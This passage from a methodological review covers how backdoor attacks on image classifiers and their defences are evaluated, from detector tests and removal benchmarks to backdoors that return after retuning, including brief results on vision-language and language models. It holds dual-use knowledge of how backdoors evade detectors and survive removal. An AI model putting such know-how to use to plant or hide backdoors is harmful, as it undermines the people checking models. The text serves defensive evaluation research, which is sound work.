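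| Backdoored models tested, none detected | Detection rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

The models should come from separate training runs and, ideally, have different target classes. The backdoor must also work in each of them.

Clean models are just as necessary in these tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that Unicorn, another detector that reconstructs triggers, tends to report every class as a backdoor target, even for models trained only on clean data. It would look perfect in a test that included only backdoored models. Most of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed don't discuss what happens when there is no attack.

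Abad and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN on ten models they had poisoned, using MNIST and CIFAR-100. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks across different networks, as well as successful attacks by AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation. Successful Narcissus attacks evaded them. On average, detection worked slightly better on ResNet18 than on the other networks.

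The test supports the view that detection depends on the attack, but its detection rates are imprecise. If a detector flags eight of ten poisoned models, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. Abad and colleagues describe only poisoned models, so Unicorn in particular may have flagged some that it would also have flagged without a backdoor.

### The TrojAI programme

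The largest tests of model detectors came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.)

*TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, August 2020) reports the first round's results on a further set of held-out models. The main score was cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the detector gives to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and the pass mark was half that, 0.3465. The top-listed entry had a loss of 0.225 (95% interval about ±0.098) and an AUROC of 0.971.

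Cross-entropy and AUROC measure different things. A detector that gives every backdoored model a 51% probability of being backdoored and every clean model 49% has a perfect AUROC, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely better than guessing. The public leaderboard of NIST, the US standards institute that helped run the tests, lists both scores and running time.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main detection strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model on any input. It was fast and worked best on smaller models when the defender had reference models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, needed far more computing time, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach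 in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops on its own from misleading patterns in its training data, such as cows usually standing on grass. These complicate the scoring of detectors because trigger inversion may find a pattern that fools a clean model, and the test then counts a real weakness as a false alarm. If the test includes no clean models, a researcher could mistake the same weakness for a successfully detected backdoor.

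Reese and colleagues also report that a detection technique that works on images often fails on language, and that adapting it took considerable work.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that tested detectors against backdoors designed to evade them. The main detection track used 3,000 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Half had backdoors, inserted using variants of BadNets and Blended that the organisers had modified for this purpose. Participants received some of the networks, labelled as clean or backdoored, and used them to build detectors for the rest.

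In another track, participants designed backdoored MNIST networks to evade the organisers' detectors. Each backdoor needed an ASR above 97%, which ruled out networks that escaped detection because the attack had failed. The organisers then used one of the best methods to create 1,000 new networks, half of them backdoored, for a final round of detection.

| AUROC | Main detection track | Final round |
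|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Best new detector | 99.98% | 100% |

MNTD learns to recognise backdoored networks from their outputs on chosen inputs, and ABS looks for individual neurons that can force a particular output. In the final round, both did no better than guessing, and Neural Cleanse did only slightly better. A paper that tested only these three could have presented the backdoors as very stealthy, although new detectors perfectly separated the same backdoored and clean networks. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors is not a strong assurance of evading all possible ones.

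The winner of the main track trained a simple model on basic summary statistics of each layer's weights. Detecting a backdoor was much easier than reconstructing its trigger. In a separate track, the best overlap between the predicted and real positions of a patch was only 28.4%.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well an ordinary defender could detect backdoors. Participants had hundreds of labelled networks produced by the same process as the test networks, which someone who downloads one unfamiliar model would not have. The participants' detectors may have learned signs of that process that other attacks don't share.

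The competition also revealed a problem with using a low AUROC as the attacker's target, because participants could gain by pushing the AUROC of some detectors below 50%. A detector with an AUROC of 30% usually ranks clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones, so a defender can reverse its scores and get 70%. A backdoor is therefore hardest to detect when the AUROC is 50%.

### Choosing strong detectors

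A paper can mislead by testing an attack only against Neural Cleanse and STRIP, as WaNet shows. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that works on every picture, and STRIP looks for a trigger that still works after the picture is blended with others. WaNet warps the whole picture, which fits neither assumption well. Passing both tests is therefore little evidence that it leaves no other traces, such as the separable features that Xu, Liu and colleagues mention.

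Nguyen and Tran adjusted WaNet's training to pass Neural Cleanse. Once a researcher has used a detector to develop an attack, passing that detector is no longer independent evidence of stealth.

A detector provides a strong test of a particular claim if it meets four conditions:

- It looks for the kind of trace that the attack supposedly avoids, using access that the defender would have under the threat model.
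- It is recent enough to represent what defenders can currently do.
- The researcher has tuned it for the dataset and network, with a threshold chosen on clean examples.
- It catches a known attack, such as BadNets, with the same dataset, network, poisoning rate and code.

The last condition is a positive control. If a detector also misses BadNets, the fault may lie in its settings or implementation, so missing the new attack is not evidence that the attack is stealthy. IBD-PSC would be a more convincing test than SCALE-UP because, in the experiments above, it caught every BadNets trigger with a quarter as many false alarms.

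Researchers who propose an attack have little reason to put effort into tuning the detectors they test it against. Even independent evaluators may leave detectors untuned. Abad and colleagues used default settings for every defence to treat them equally, and acknowledge that this probably underestimated several of them.

### What a bounded claim looks like

No finite set of detectors can prove that a backdoor is undetectable. Tajalli and colleagues make the same point about metrics and visual checks, since none can cover every possible detection strategy. One successful detection is enough to show that the backdoor leaves at least one usable trace. If a detector fails, the result shows only that this method found no trace with the settings used.

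New detectors can also rely on different evidence. PRISM, which Xu, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2026, does not use the suspect model's features or weights. Instead, a separate vision-language model, trained on pictures and text, checks whether each predicted class fits the picture and replaces the prediction if it doesn't. Xu, Yang and colleagues report that PRISM reduced ASR to below 1% on CIFAR-10. Hiding an attack inside the suspect model does not protect it from this outside check, but the check depends on how well the second model recognizes the classes.

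Evading current detectors may be enough for an attack that only needs to work once, soon after release, because defenders can only use the detectors that exist at the time. But a defender who keeps a model or training set can scan it again years later with better detectors.

A bounded claim includes the threat model, dataset, network, poisoning rate, detectors and error rates. With invented numbers, it might read: "We poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 and trained 20 ResNet18 networks, with an average ASR of 96%. At a 5% false positive rate, SPECTRE and CT caught at most 12% of the poisoned images, compared with at least 97% for BadNets in the same set-up." These results would support a claim that the attack evades two detectors of training images under those conditions, but not a claim about Neural Cleanse, other networks or future detectors.

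## Testing whether the backdoor survives removal

A removal method changes the weights of a trained model so that the trigger stops working. The defender can apply one without knowing the trigger, or even whether the model has a backdoor. Evading detectors is therefore of limited use to an attacker if routine removal erases the backdoor.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning disables neurons or channels that seem to contribute to the backdoor. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean images, often with an extra step that pushes it away from its backdoored state. The table lists the nine removal methods that Xu, Liu and colleagues tested in 2025, with the amount of clean data each one used as a percentage of the training set (1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images).

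| Method | Type | What it does | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning (FP) | Pruning | Removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes | 5% |
| ANP | Pruning | Adds noise to neurons to activate a possible backdoor, then removes the most sensitive ones | 1% |
| RNP | Pruning | Makes the model unlearn and relearn clean images, then removes the neurons this exposes | 1% |
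| CLP | Pruning | Removes channels with an unusually high Lipschitz bound | None |
| Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Continues ordinary training | 1% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | Reduces unusually large weights | 1% |
| I-BAU | Fine-tuning | Finds image changes that mislead the model and trains it to resist them | 1% |
| FST | Fine-tuning | Moves the features away from those of the backdoored model | 1% |
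| BTI-DBF | Fine-tuning | Reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 5% |

Min, Pham and Sun object that many removal methods depend on large sets of clean images, which can be impractical or expensive to collect. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* cites evidence that results also vary with the source of these images. Reports of removal tests should therefore give the number of clean images and their source.

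### Four numbers to report

A paper that tests backdoor removal needs to report clean accuracy and ASR both before and after the removal. When Xu, Liu and colleagues applied ANP to BadNets on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.13% to 91.60% and ASR from 100% to 1.06%. If a paper gave only the final ASR, readers couldn't tell whether the backdoor had ever worked or whether the removal method had ruined the model.

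Accuracy on each class matters here too. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* reports that in a test of ANP against BadNets on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 1.91 percentage points overall but by 52 points in the target class. Checking only the target class isn't enough either, because in 36 of the paper's 48 combinations of dataset, attack and removal method, the target was not the worst-hit class in any repeat.

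### Twelve attacks against nine removal methods

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested 12 earlier attacks against the nine removal methods above and eight detectors. The next table gives the attack success rates for nine of those attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18. The attacks that poison data used a 5% poisoning rate.

| Attack | Before | Average after pruning | Average after fine-tuning | Lowest after any method | Highest after any method |
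|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 1.1% | 76.0% |
| Blend | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% | 0.3% | 100% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Input-Aware | 97.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| Bpp | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 26.8% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% | 98.1% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| DFST | 100% | 28.4% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
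| DFBA | 100% | 5.0% | 54.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

Pruning almost eliminated WaNet's backdoor but left BadNets with an average ASR of about a third, even though WaNet's slight warp is much harder to see than the BadNets patch.

The averages combine very different results. For BadNets, ASR was 71.7% after FP, 49.0% after CLP, 13.8% after RNP and 1.1% after ANP. A defender would normally pick one method and, without the trigger, couldn't tell whether it was a good choice. The lowest ASR in each row shows whether a known method can remove the backdoor, and the highest shows how often the attack would still succeed after an unlucky choice.

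The paper counts an attack as failed when its ASR drops below 60%, and by that standard all 12 attacks failed against at least one removal method. The standard is lenient for a defender, since a trigger that works half the time is still dangerous. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the threshold, because FT-SAM alone brought the ASR of all 12 attacks below 25%.

Grond survived removal better, with an ASR of at least 76.9% after every removal method, although Xu, Liu and colleagues had an interest in their own attack doing well. Grond also assumes that the attacker controls training and the weights, which a BadNets attacker doesn't need to do. Such control isn't enough to survive removal, since the attacker also has it in WaNet, Input-Aware and DFST.

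Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, but got quite different results for some of the same pairs. After CLP, their WaNet model still had an ASR of 61.9%, compared with 2.1% in the 2025 study, and its clean accuracy had dropped from 87.3% to 59.7%. CLP uses no clean data, so the difference must come from the backdoored model, the pruning settings or both. For I-BAU on BadNets, the ASR was lower in the 2026 study, at 1.5% compared with 76.0% in the 2025 study. Zhu and colleagues gave the defender five times as much clean data in that test, which may explain some of the difference.

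### Results on larger datasets

Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP on GTSRB and ImageNet200, their 200-class subset of ImageNet. CLP's results changed the most. The table gives the ASR after CLP.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 49.0% | 0.5% | 64.9% |
| Blend | 0.5% | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| WaNet | 2.12% | 18.1% | 99.78% |
| Input-Aware | 0.7% | 14.6% | 84.5% |
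| Bpp | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Narcissus | 97.8% | 97.6% | 86.4% |

Tests on CIFAR-10 alone would have suggested that CLP removes the WaNet backdoor, but CLP had practically no effect on ImageNet200. The dataset may not be the cause, because the ImageNet200 networks were InceptionNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional design, while the other two columns are for ResNet18.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests that the network matters. On CIFAR-10, CLP lowered the ASR of a simplified version of Grond in an InceptionNeXt network only from 96.8% to 96.6%. Testing WaNet on both networks with both datasets would distinguish between the two explanations.

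FT-SAM still reduced the attack success of BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Input-Aware and Bpp to below 3% on ImageNet200. But it left AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, at 98.9%, compared with 1.2% on CIFAR-10. AdvDoor also stayed above 60% after I-BAU and CLP. The finding that every earlier attack fails against some removal method therefore holds for the nine methods tested on CIFAR-10, but not for the three tested on ImageNet200.

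### Two combined scores

BackdoorBench condenses the four numbers into a defence effectiveness rate (DER). With all rates written as fractions:

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

DER ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a better defence. Three cases show how it behaves:

- **ANP on BadNets.** ASR drops by 0.9894 and accuracy by 0.0153, so DER is (0.9894 − 0.0153 + 1) / 2, or about 0.99.
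- **A defence that does nothing.** Both drops are zero, so DER is 0.5.
- **A defence that ruins the model.** ASR drops from 100% to 0% and accuracy from 94% to 10%, so DER is (1 − 0.84 + 1) / 2, or 0.58.

The ruined model, such as a network that labels every picture "truck", is no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Its DER is still higher than the DER for leaving the backdoored model alone.

Wu and colleagues added a second score, the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy:

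RIR = [max(0, gain in robust accuracy) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

RIR handles the truck example much better. If airplane is the target and robust accuracy was zero before the defence, it rises to 11.1%, because 1,000 of the 9,000 triggered images from other classes show trucks. RIR is then (0.111 − 0.84 + 1) / 2, or 0.14, far below the 0.5 for doing nothing. RIR also does not rise when a defence merely moves triggered images from the target class to another wrong class.

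Both scores depend on the model's performance before the defence. Adap-Patch had an ASR of only 30.1% in one CIFAR-10 experiment by Tajalli and colleagues, so even a perfect defence would get a DER of 0.65. On Tiny ImageNet, where a PreAct-ResNet18 has a clean accuracy of about 58%, RIR can hardly exceed 0.79. DER also ignores any increase in ASR. Either score can help sort a large table of results, but readers still need the four numbers used to calculate it.

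### Attack against defence in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, giving 192 pairs for each combination of dataset, network and poisoning rate. The defences include removal methods, filters for training data and special training procedures. In their overview of results for a PreAct-ResNet18 at 5% poisoning, most defences reduced ASR without much loss of clean accuracy.

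BadNets was easy to counter, with a high DER under most defences. Blended, from the same year, had a low DER under most defences on all four datasets. Xu, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with fine-tuning, where the average ASR was 62.0% for Blended and 29.8% for BadNets. A removal method tested only on BadNets will therefore tend to look better than it is, and outlasting only BadNets is weak evidence that a new attack is hard to remove.

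More poison didn't always make a backdoor harder to remove. With plain fine-tuning, FP, Neural Cleanse and NAD (which trains the model to imitate the attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy), the remaining ASR typically rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning rate increased. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to heavily poisoned models fitting clean images less well, which makes fine-tuning change their weights more. ANP also removed backdoors more easily at high poisoning rates. Against SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to images, it removed 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%, and only at 10% did the poisoned images stop clustering together in feature space.

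CLP showed the opposite pattern, usually leaving a higher ASR at higher poisoning rates. So whether one attack looks more durable than another can depend on the poisoning rate and removal method a paper uses.

Results also depend on the defense's settings. Wu and colleagues found that the pruning thresholds of ANP and CLP strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. NAD needed a strong imitation step to remove Blended, but too strong a step badly damaged accuracy. Researchers have the trigger, so they can search for settings that balance ASR against accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, for example, selects the most accurate version of each repaired model among those with an ASR of at most 10%. A real defender couldn't apply that rule, so the results are closer to the best a method can do than to what a user should expect.

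### Removal on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences at their default settings against five attacks on four networks. On MNIST, NAD and PDB (which plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's) mostly achieved high accuracy and low ASR. The next table gives CIFAR-100 results for some of the defences, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Defence | When it acts | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 5% poison | ASR, 5% poison |
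|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | After training | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| I-BAU | After training | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| AIBD | After training | 3.6% | 2.8% | 17.4% |
| PDB | During training | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
| Metasift | Before training | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |

The column for unpoisoned models is a control. Accuracy under I-BAU was about as low without a backdoor as with one, so the defence must have caused most of the damage. A user who cleans every downloaded model as a precaution would lose that accuracy each time.

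On ImageNet-1K, almost every defence either left a high ASR or reduced accuracy to nearly zero. NAD and I-BAU, which repair finished models, both failed in the second way. PDB and AIBD were among the defences that didn't finish within ten hours. Only Metasift worked well, with an ASR of at most 1% and an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%, but it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

Default settings tuned for small datasets may be wrong for large ones, an objection that Abad and colleagues partly concede. The sensitivity that Wu and colleagues found makes this plausible. Metasift also works on ImageNet-1K but gets 12% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is more likely due to unsuitable settings than to the difficulty of CIFAR-100.

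The objection is stronger for ruined accuracy than for a high remaining ASR. Any defender with some clean test images would notice that accuracy had collapsed and could try gentler settings, but wouldn't notice that the backdoor still worked. Default settings may therefore be a fair test of whether a defence removes the backdoor. The ImageNet-1K results show that these defences don't work there without adjustment, but not that careful tuning would fail too.

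Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. Removal can be unreliable even when the backdoored model stays the same. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* describes three attempts to repair one WaNet model on CIFAR-100 with NAD, only one of which reduced ASR to 10%. Researchers should repeat the removal on a fixed model as well as on newly trained ones, and report the spread.

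### Backdoors that return

A low ASR after removal can mean that the model has lost the backdoor, or only that the trigger no longer activates what remains of it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) test this by retuning, which means briefly training the repaired model on 1,000 images, a few of which have the original trigger and the target label, and measuring ASR again. A clean model learns little of the backdoor from so few triggered images, so a rapid rise in ASR suggests that the repaired model had kept part of it.

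After five passes through those images, ASR had returned to an average of about 82% for models repaired with ANP and 85% for those repaired with FST. It stayed low for clean models and for models fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels, a repair that requires knowing the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Before removal, the models averaged 90.3% clean accuracy and 97.0% ASR.

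| Removal method | Accuracy after removal | ASR after removal | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

SAU, which trains the model to resist adversarial perturbations, had the lowest ASR of the five existing methods after removal but the highest after retuning. By the usual four numbers, it would have ranked first. Min, Qin and colleagues designed PAM to withstand retuning. BI-BAU is Zhu and colleagues' own new method, so its good result needs independent confirmation. It also lowers accuracy by about six points.

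Retuning can also teach the model a trigger from scratch. For Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, ASR rose from 2.6% to 70.8% even after fine-tuning with the real trigger. Part of the rise for the other methods on Refool may therefore come from new learning. For each attack, the proper comparison is with a clean model that has had the same retuning.

Most attackers couldn't retrain a model after the defender has repaired it, so a high ASR after retuning doesn't mean that the original trigger still works. That high ASR matters more if the owner later fine-tunes the model on images from an untrusted source. Min, Qin and colleagues also reactivated backdoors by changing only the input images, but the first version of this attack also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty to limit that effect.

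*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) looks for traces of the backdoor inside the network by identifying the neurons related to it and measuring how similarly they behave before and after the defence. This similarity stayed high under various defences, even where ASR was low. The measurement requires the original backdoored model, so it is more useful to researchers than to users.

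Two studies from late 2026 found the same problem beyond image classifiers. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that after Fine-Pruning or CLP, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR in a model for images and text. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* tested small add-ons to language models. After removal, one pass over five poisoned examples raised ASR from 0% to 100%, while the base model, which had no backdoor, stayed at 0%. In a second experiment on Chinese phishing text, the base model reached 25% after one pass, so the repaired model's return to 100% there may partly reflect new learning.

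## Judging a published result

The following abstract is invented, but it resembles many real ones:

"We introduce a new backdoor attack on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it has an attack success rate of 99.8%, and the model keeps a clean accuracy of 94.1%. The attack is stealthy because people cannot see the trigger and Neural Cleanse does not find the backdoor."

### What the abstract supports

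On CIFAR-10, an attack success rate of 99.8% means the trigger worked on about 8,982 of the 9,000 test images outside the target class. This is good evidence of a working backdoor if the same trigger has little effect on a clean network. It doesn't show that the attack is better than older ones, because six of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 reached at least 99.8%, including BadNets and Blend from 2017.

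A reader also needs the number of poisoned images and the number of training runs. The best of five WaNet runs in the same study also scored 99.8%, but the worst scored 63.6%. Results on a second dataset would help too, since Bpp scored 99.8% on CIFAR-10 but 73.6% on Imagenette. Including images of the target class would change a rate this high by only a fraction of a point, so it hardly matters whether the researchers left them out.

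The network still classifies ordinary pictures well, with a clean accuracy of 94.1%, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the backdoor changed its accuracy. The change would be a loss of 0.6 points relative to the clean ResNet18 trained by Tajalli and colleagues (94.7%), a loss of 1.5 points relative to the clean ResNet-18 in the Narcissus paper (95.59%), or a gain of almost half a point relative to the clean PreAct-ResNet18 in BackdoorBench (93.65%). Measuring the backdoor's effect requires a clean network trained with the same recipe. Even a loss of 0.6 points could be serious if it all fell on one class, whose accuracy would then drop by six points.

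A claim that people cannot see the trigger is only about the images, and it needs a test with people or at least image measurements. It gives almost no information about the features or weights. For example, Bpp has the faintest trigger of the ten attacks but is among the more conspicuous in the weights.

The Neural Cleanse result adds very little evidence of stealth, because that detector dates from 2019 and works less well on triggers that change the whole picture. WaNet passed the same test, yet pruning nearly eliminated its backdoor. If the researchers tried Neural Cleanse on only one model, a detector that catches as many as 95% of such models could still have missed it. There is also no sign that Neural Cleanse caught BadNets in the same set-up, so it may not have been working.

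The abstract also omits the threat model. If the attack is data poisoning, the obvious missing test is a detector of poisoned training images.

### What 183 defence papers report

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers that propose backdoor defences, nearly all from nine major AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and counted how often the evaluations had gaps like these. Their counts describe how researchers test defences, not how they test attacks.

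| In the defence papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Test on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Test on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence | About 58% (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
| Report ASR | About 65% (AI), 80% (security) |
| Report clean accuracy | About 48% (AI), 39% (security) |
| Report the attack's stealthiness | 9 papers, or 5% |
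| Report running time | About 5% |
| Provide source code | About 80% |

The survey is inconsistent about the 73%. Its introduction says that this share of defences was tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while its conclusion says they were tested *only* on those two datasets. A paper that uses CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet-1K would fit the first description but not the second. The introduction's version is more plausible, because the survey also found that most defences are tested on three datasets. But the introduction is less reliable on adaptive attackers. It describes tests against them as almost non-existent, which contradicts the survey's own figure of 58%.

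The low figures for clean accuracy have a partly innocent explanation. A detector that only flags suspicious models doesn't change them, so its inventors may have no new accuracy to report. But the figures for ASR and clean accuracy imply that at least 17% of the papers from AI conferences, and at least 41% of those from security conferences, report ASR without clean accuracy. Readers of those papers can't rule out that the defence stopped the backdoor by ruining the model. (Abad and colleagues also complain about inconsistent names for measures, so they may have missed some papers that use another term.)

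Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of papers on attacks against image classifiers. The nearest is a review from a neighbouring field, vertical federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together, each holding different information about the same people or objects. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covered nine attacks and four defences. Each method's inventors had tested it on CIFAR-10, usually against few competing methods, and more than half of the 13 methods had no official code.

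Zhao and colleagues then ran the nine attacks under one set of conditions. Three had success rates between 10% and 26% on CIFAR-10, where published rates often exceed 80%. The shared settings may have suited some attacks badly, so the drop doesn't prove that the original results were wrong. The sample is also too small, and the setting too unusual, to represent ordinary image attacks.

### How attacks and defences can both succeed

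New attacks and new defences often succeed in the papers that introduce them. These results can all be accurate if each paper tests mainly against older methods.

| | Older defences | Recent defences |
|---|---|---|
| **Older attacks** | Covered by many papers and benchmarks | Defence papers test here, and the defence usually wins |
| **Recent attacks** | Attack papers test here, and the attack usually wins | Few tests |

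Someone choosing a defence today needs the bottom right cell, which neither paper fills.

The evidence is better for defence papers. According to Abad and colleagues, these papers test BadNets and Blend most often, and none of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021. (They name SIG as the newest and date it to 2021, but it appeared in 2019.) The defences these papers most often compare against are no newer than 2021 either.

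The evidence on attack papers is limited to examples. *DSBA* (2026) presents an attack on models that learn from unlabelled images. What the paper calls "advanced defenses" include Neural Cleanse and STRIP, both from 2019, and Grad-CAM, a 2017 method for highlighting the parts of a picture that influence a prediction. Lin and colleagues tested their attack on the full ImageNet-1K, which few others do, but the removal methods they tried were plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning from 2018 and NAD from 2021. They did not try FT-SAM, which weakened all 12 attacks in the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier.

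Some attack papers do better. *HAMLOCK* (2025), whose attack changes both a model and the hardware running it, covers older defences such as Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning as well as newer ones such as IBD-PSC. It also explains that it leaves out defences that act during training because the attacker tampers with a model that has already been trained.

Researchers understandably use old methods, because the code usually works and years of published results make comparison easier. BadNets is also useful as a control. In 2022, Wu and colleagues were already calling evaluations of new methods "often unthorough", which they blamed on the pace of the field and the difficulty of reproducing others' work.

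In an adaptive test, researchers design a new attack against their own new defence, which can partly fill the empty cell. But they have little incentive to make that attack strong, so it matters how hard they tried.

### A defence paper from August 2026

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* is a good example of current practice and more thorough than most papers in the survey. Its defence, Trapping and Removing, adds a small side branch to a network before training. Poisoned images share a trigger, which makes them easy to learn, so the branch tends to absorb the backdoor. Extra training terms keep the backdoor there, and the defender deletes the branch at the end.

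The paper tests ten attacks published between 2017 and 2025, four of them clean-label, and compares the defence with ten others. It also reports accuracy after training on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, which was 90.4% with the defence and 91.2% without it. Two of the competing defences lowered it to about 70%. Training with the defence took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 for normal training and 2,159 to 13,691 for six competing defences. The code is public.

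The paper also describes three adaptive attacks, whose success rates under the defence were 0%, 0.01% and 1.9%. These low rates are weaker evidence for the defence than they seem, because the attacker optimises the triggers on one network and the defender then trains a new one from scratch. The paper suggests that the triggers transfer poorly to a newly trained network. Training a network from scratch on the same images without the defence would show how much of the protection comes from retraining alone.

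The default poisoning rate is 10%, or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and further tests go down to 1%, but several attacks work at 0.3%. The defence depends on the side branch learning the trigger early in training, which is probably harder with fewer poisoned images. A test at 0.3% could therefore change a reader's opinion of the defence more than a test on another dataset would.

The size of the side branch strongly affects how well the defense works against some attacks. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, the recommended branch of two blocks left an ASR of 1.3%, but one block left 81.7% and three blocks left 80.4%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell that the size was wrong. The paper gives a rule for choosing the size from the network's structure, and the rule also worked against WaNet on the other convolutional networks tested. The rule would be more convincing if it also worked when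 someone else applied it to a new attack without adjusting anything.

The ImageNet-1K test is narrow. It uses only BadNets, on transformers trained on clean data and then fine-tuned on poisoned data. The paper describes this case as easier to defend. At a 1% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked in only one of the three transformers.

Average accuracy mostly hides the loss of accuracy on the target class. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell by about one point compared with a clean model, but accuracy on the target class fell from 90.8% to 84.4%. The paper reports its main results as single figures with no measure of spread, and it doesn't measure the stealth of the attacks.

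The paper is good evidence that the defence works against many kinds of data poisoning at high poisoning rates, but weaker evidence about attacks that use a few hundred images.

### A reporting checklist

The checklist below combines the recommendations for testing defences at the end of Abad and colleagues' survey with Tajalli and colleagues' template for reporting attacks. Its order reflects a judgement about which missing item would most change a reader's conclusion.

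| | What to report | Why it matters | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the attacker controls, the poisoning rate and the number of altered images | Determines which defences are relevant | Tajalli and colleagues (except the number of images) |
| 2 | ASR and clean accuracy together, with and without each defence | A backdoor that never worked can look stealthy or easy to remove | Both |
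| 3 | Recent defences or attacks of different kinds, and an adaptive test | Pruning cut WaNet's ASR from 99% to under 3% | Abad and colleagues |
| 4 | A harder dataset and a different type of network | Adap-Patch fell from 92% on CIFAR-10 to 3% on CIFAR-100 | Abad and colleagues |
| 5 | Several runs, with their spread | WaNet ranged from 64% to almost 100% | Abad and colleagues |
| 6 | Stealth measurements for images, features and weights, or a claim limited to one of them | A faint trigger can leave strong traces in the weights | Both |
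| 7 | For defences, the effect on a clean model | I-BAU lowered accuracy about as much without a backdoor as with one | Abad and colleagues |
| 8 | Code, settings and running time | Lets others check the result and judge whether they can afford the method | Abad and colleagues |

The two groups differ on how to establish stealth. Abad and colleagues would let a defence paper either measure it or choose attacks known for being stealthy in a particular respect. Reputations can be wrong, as the disagreement over Grond shows. A reasonable compromise is to choose attacks by reputation but measure their stealth at least once on the networks actually trained.

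They also use defences for different purposes. Abad and colleagues test defences to learn which works. Tajalli and colleagues use a defence's result as an outside check on their measurements, because a backdoor may leave traces that no current defence uses. An attack paper that claims stealth in general therefore needs both items 3 and 6, but one that claims only an invisible trigger can skip the measurements of features and weights.

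Abad and colleagues recommend either running all competing methods at their default settings or tuning each with the same effort. A paper that tunes its own method and runs the others at their defaults can't show that its method is better.

### Objections to asking for more tests

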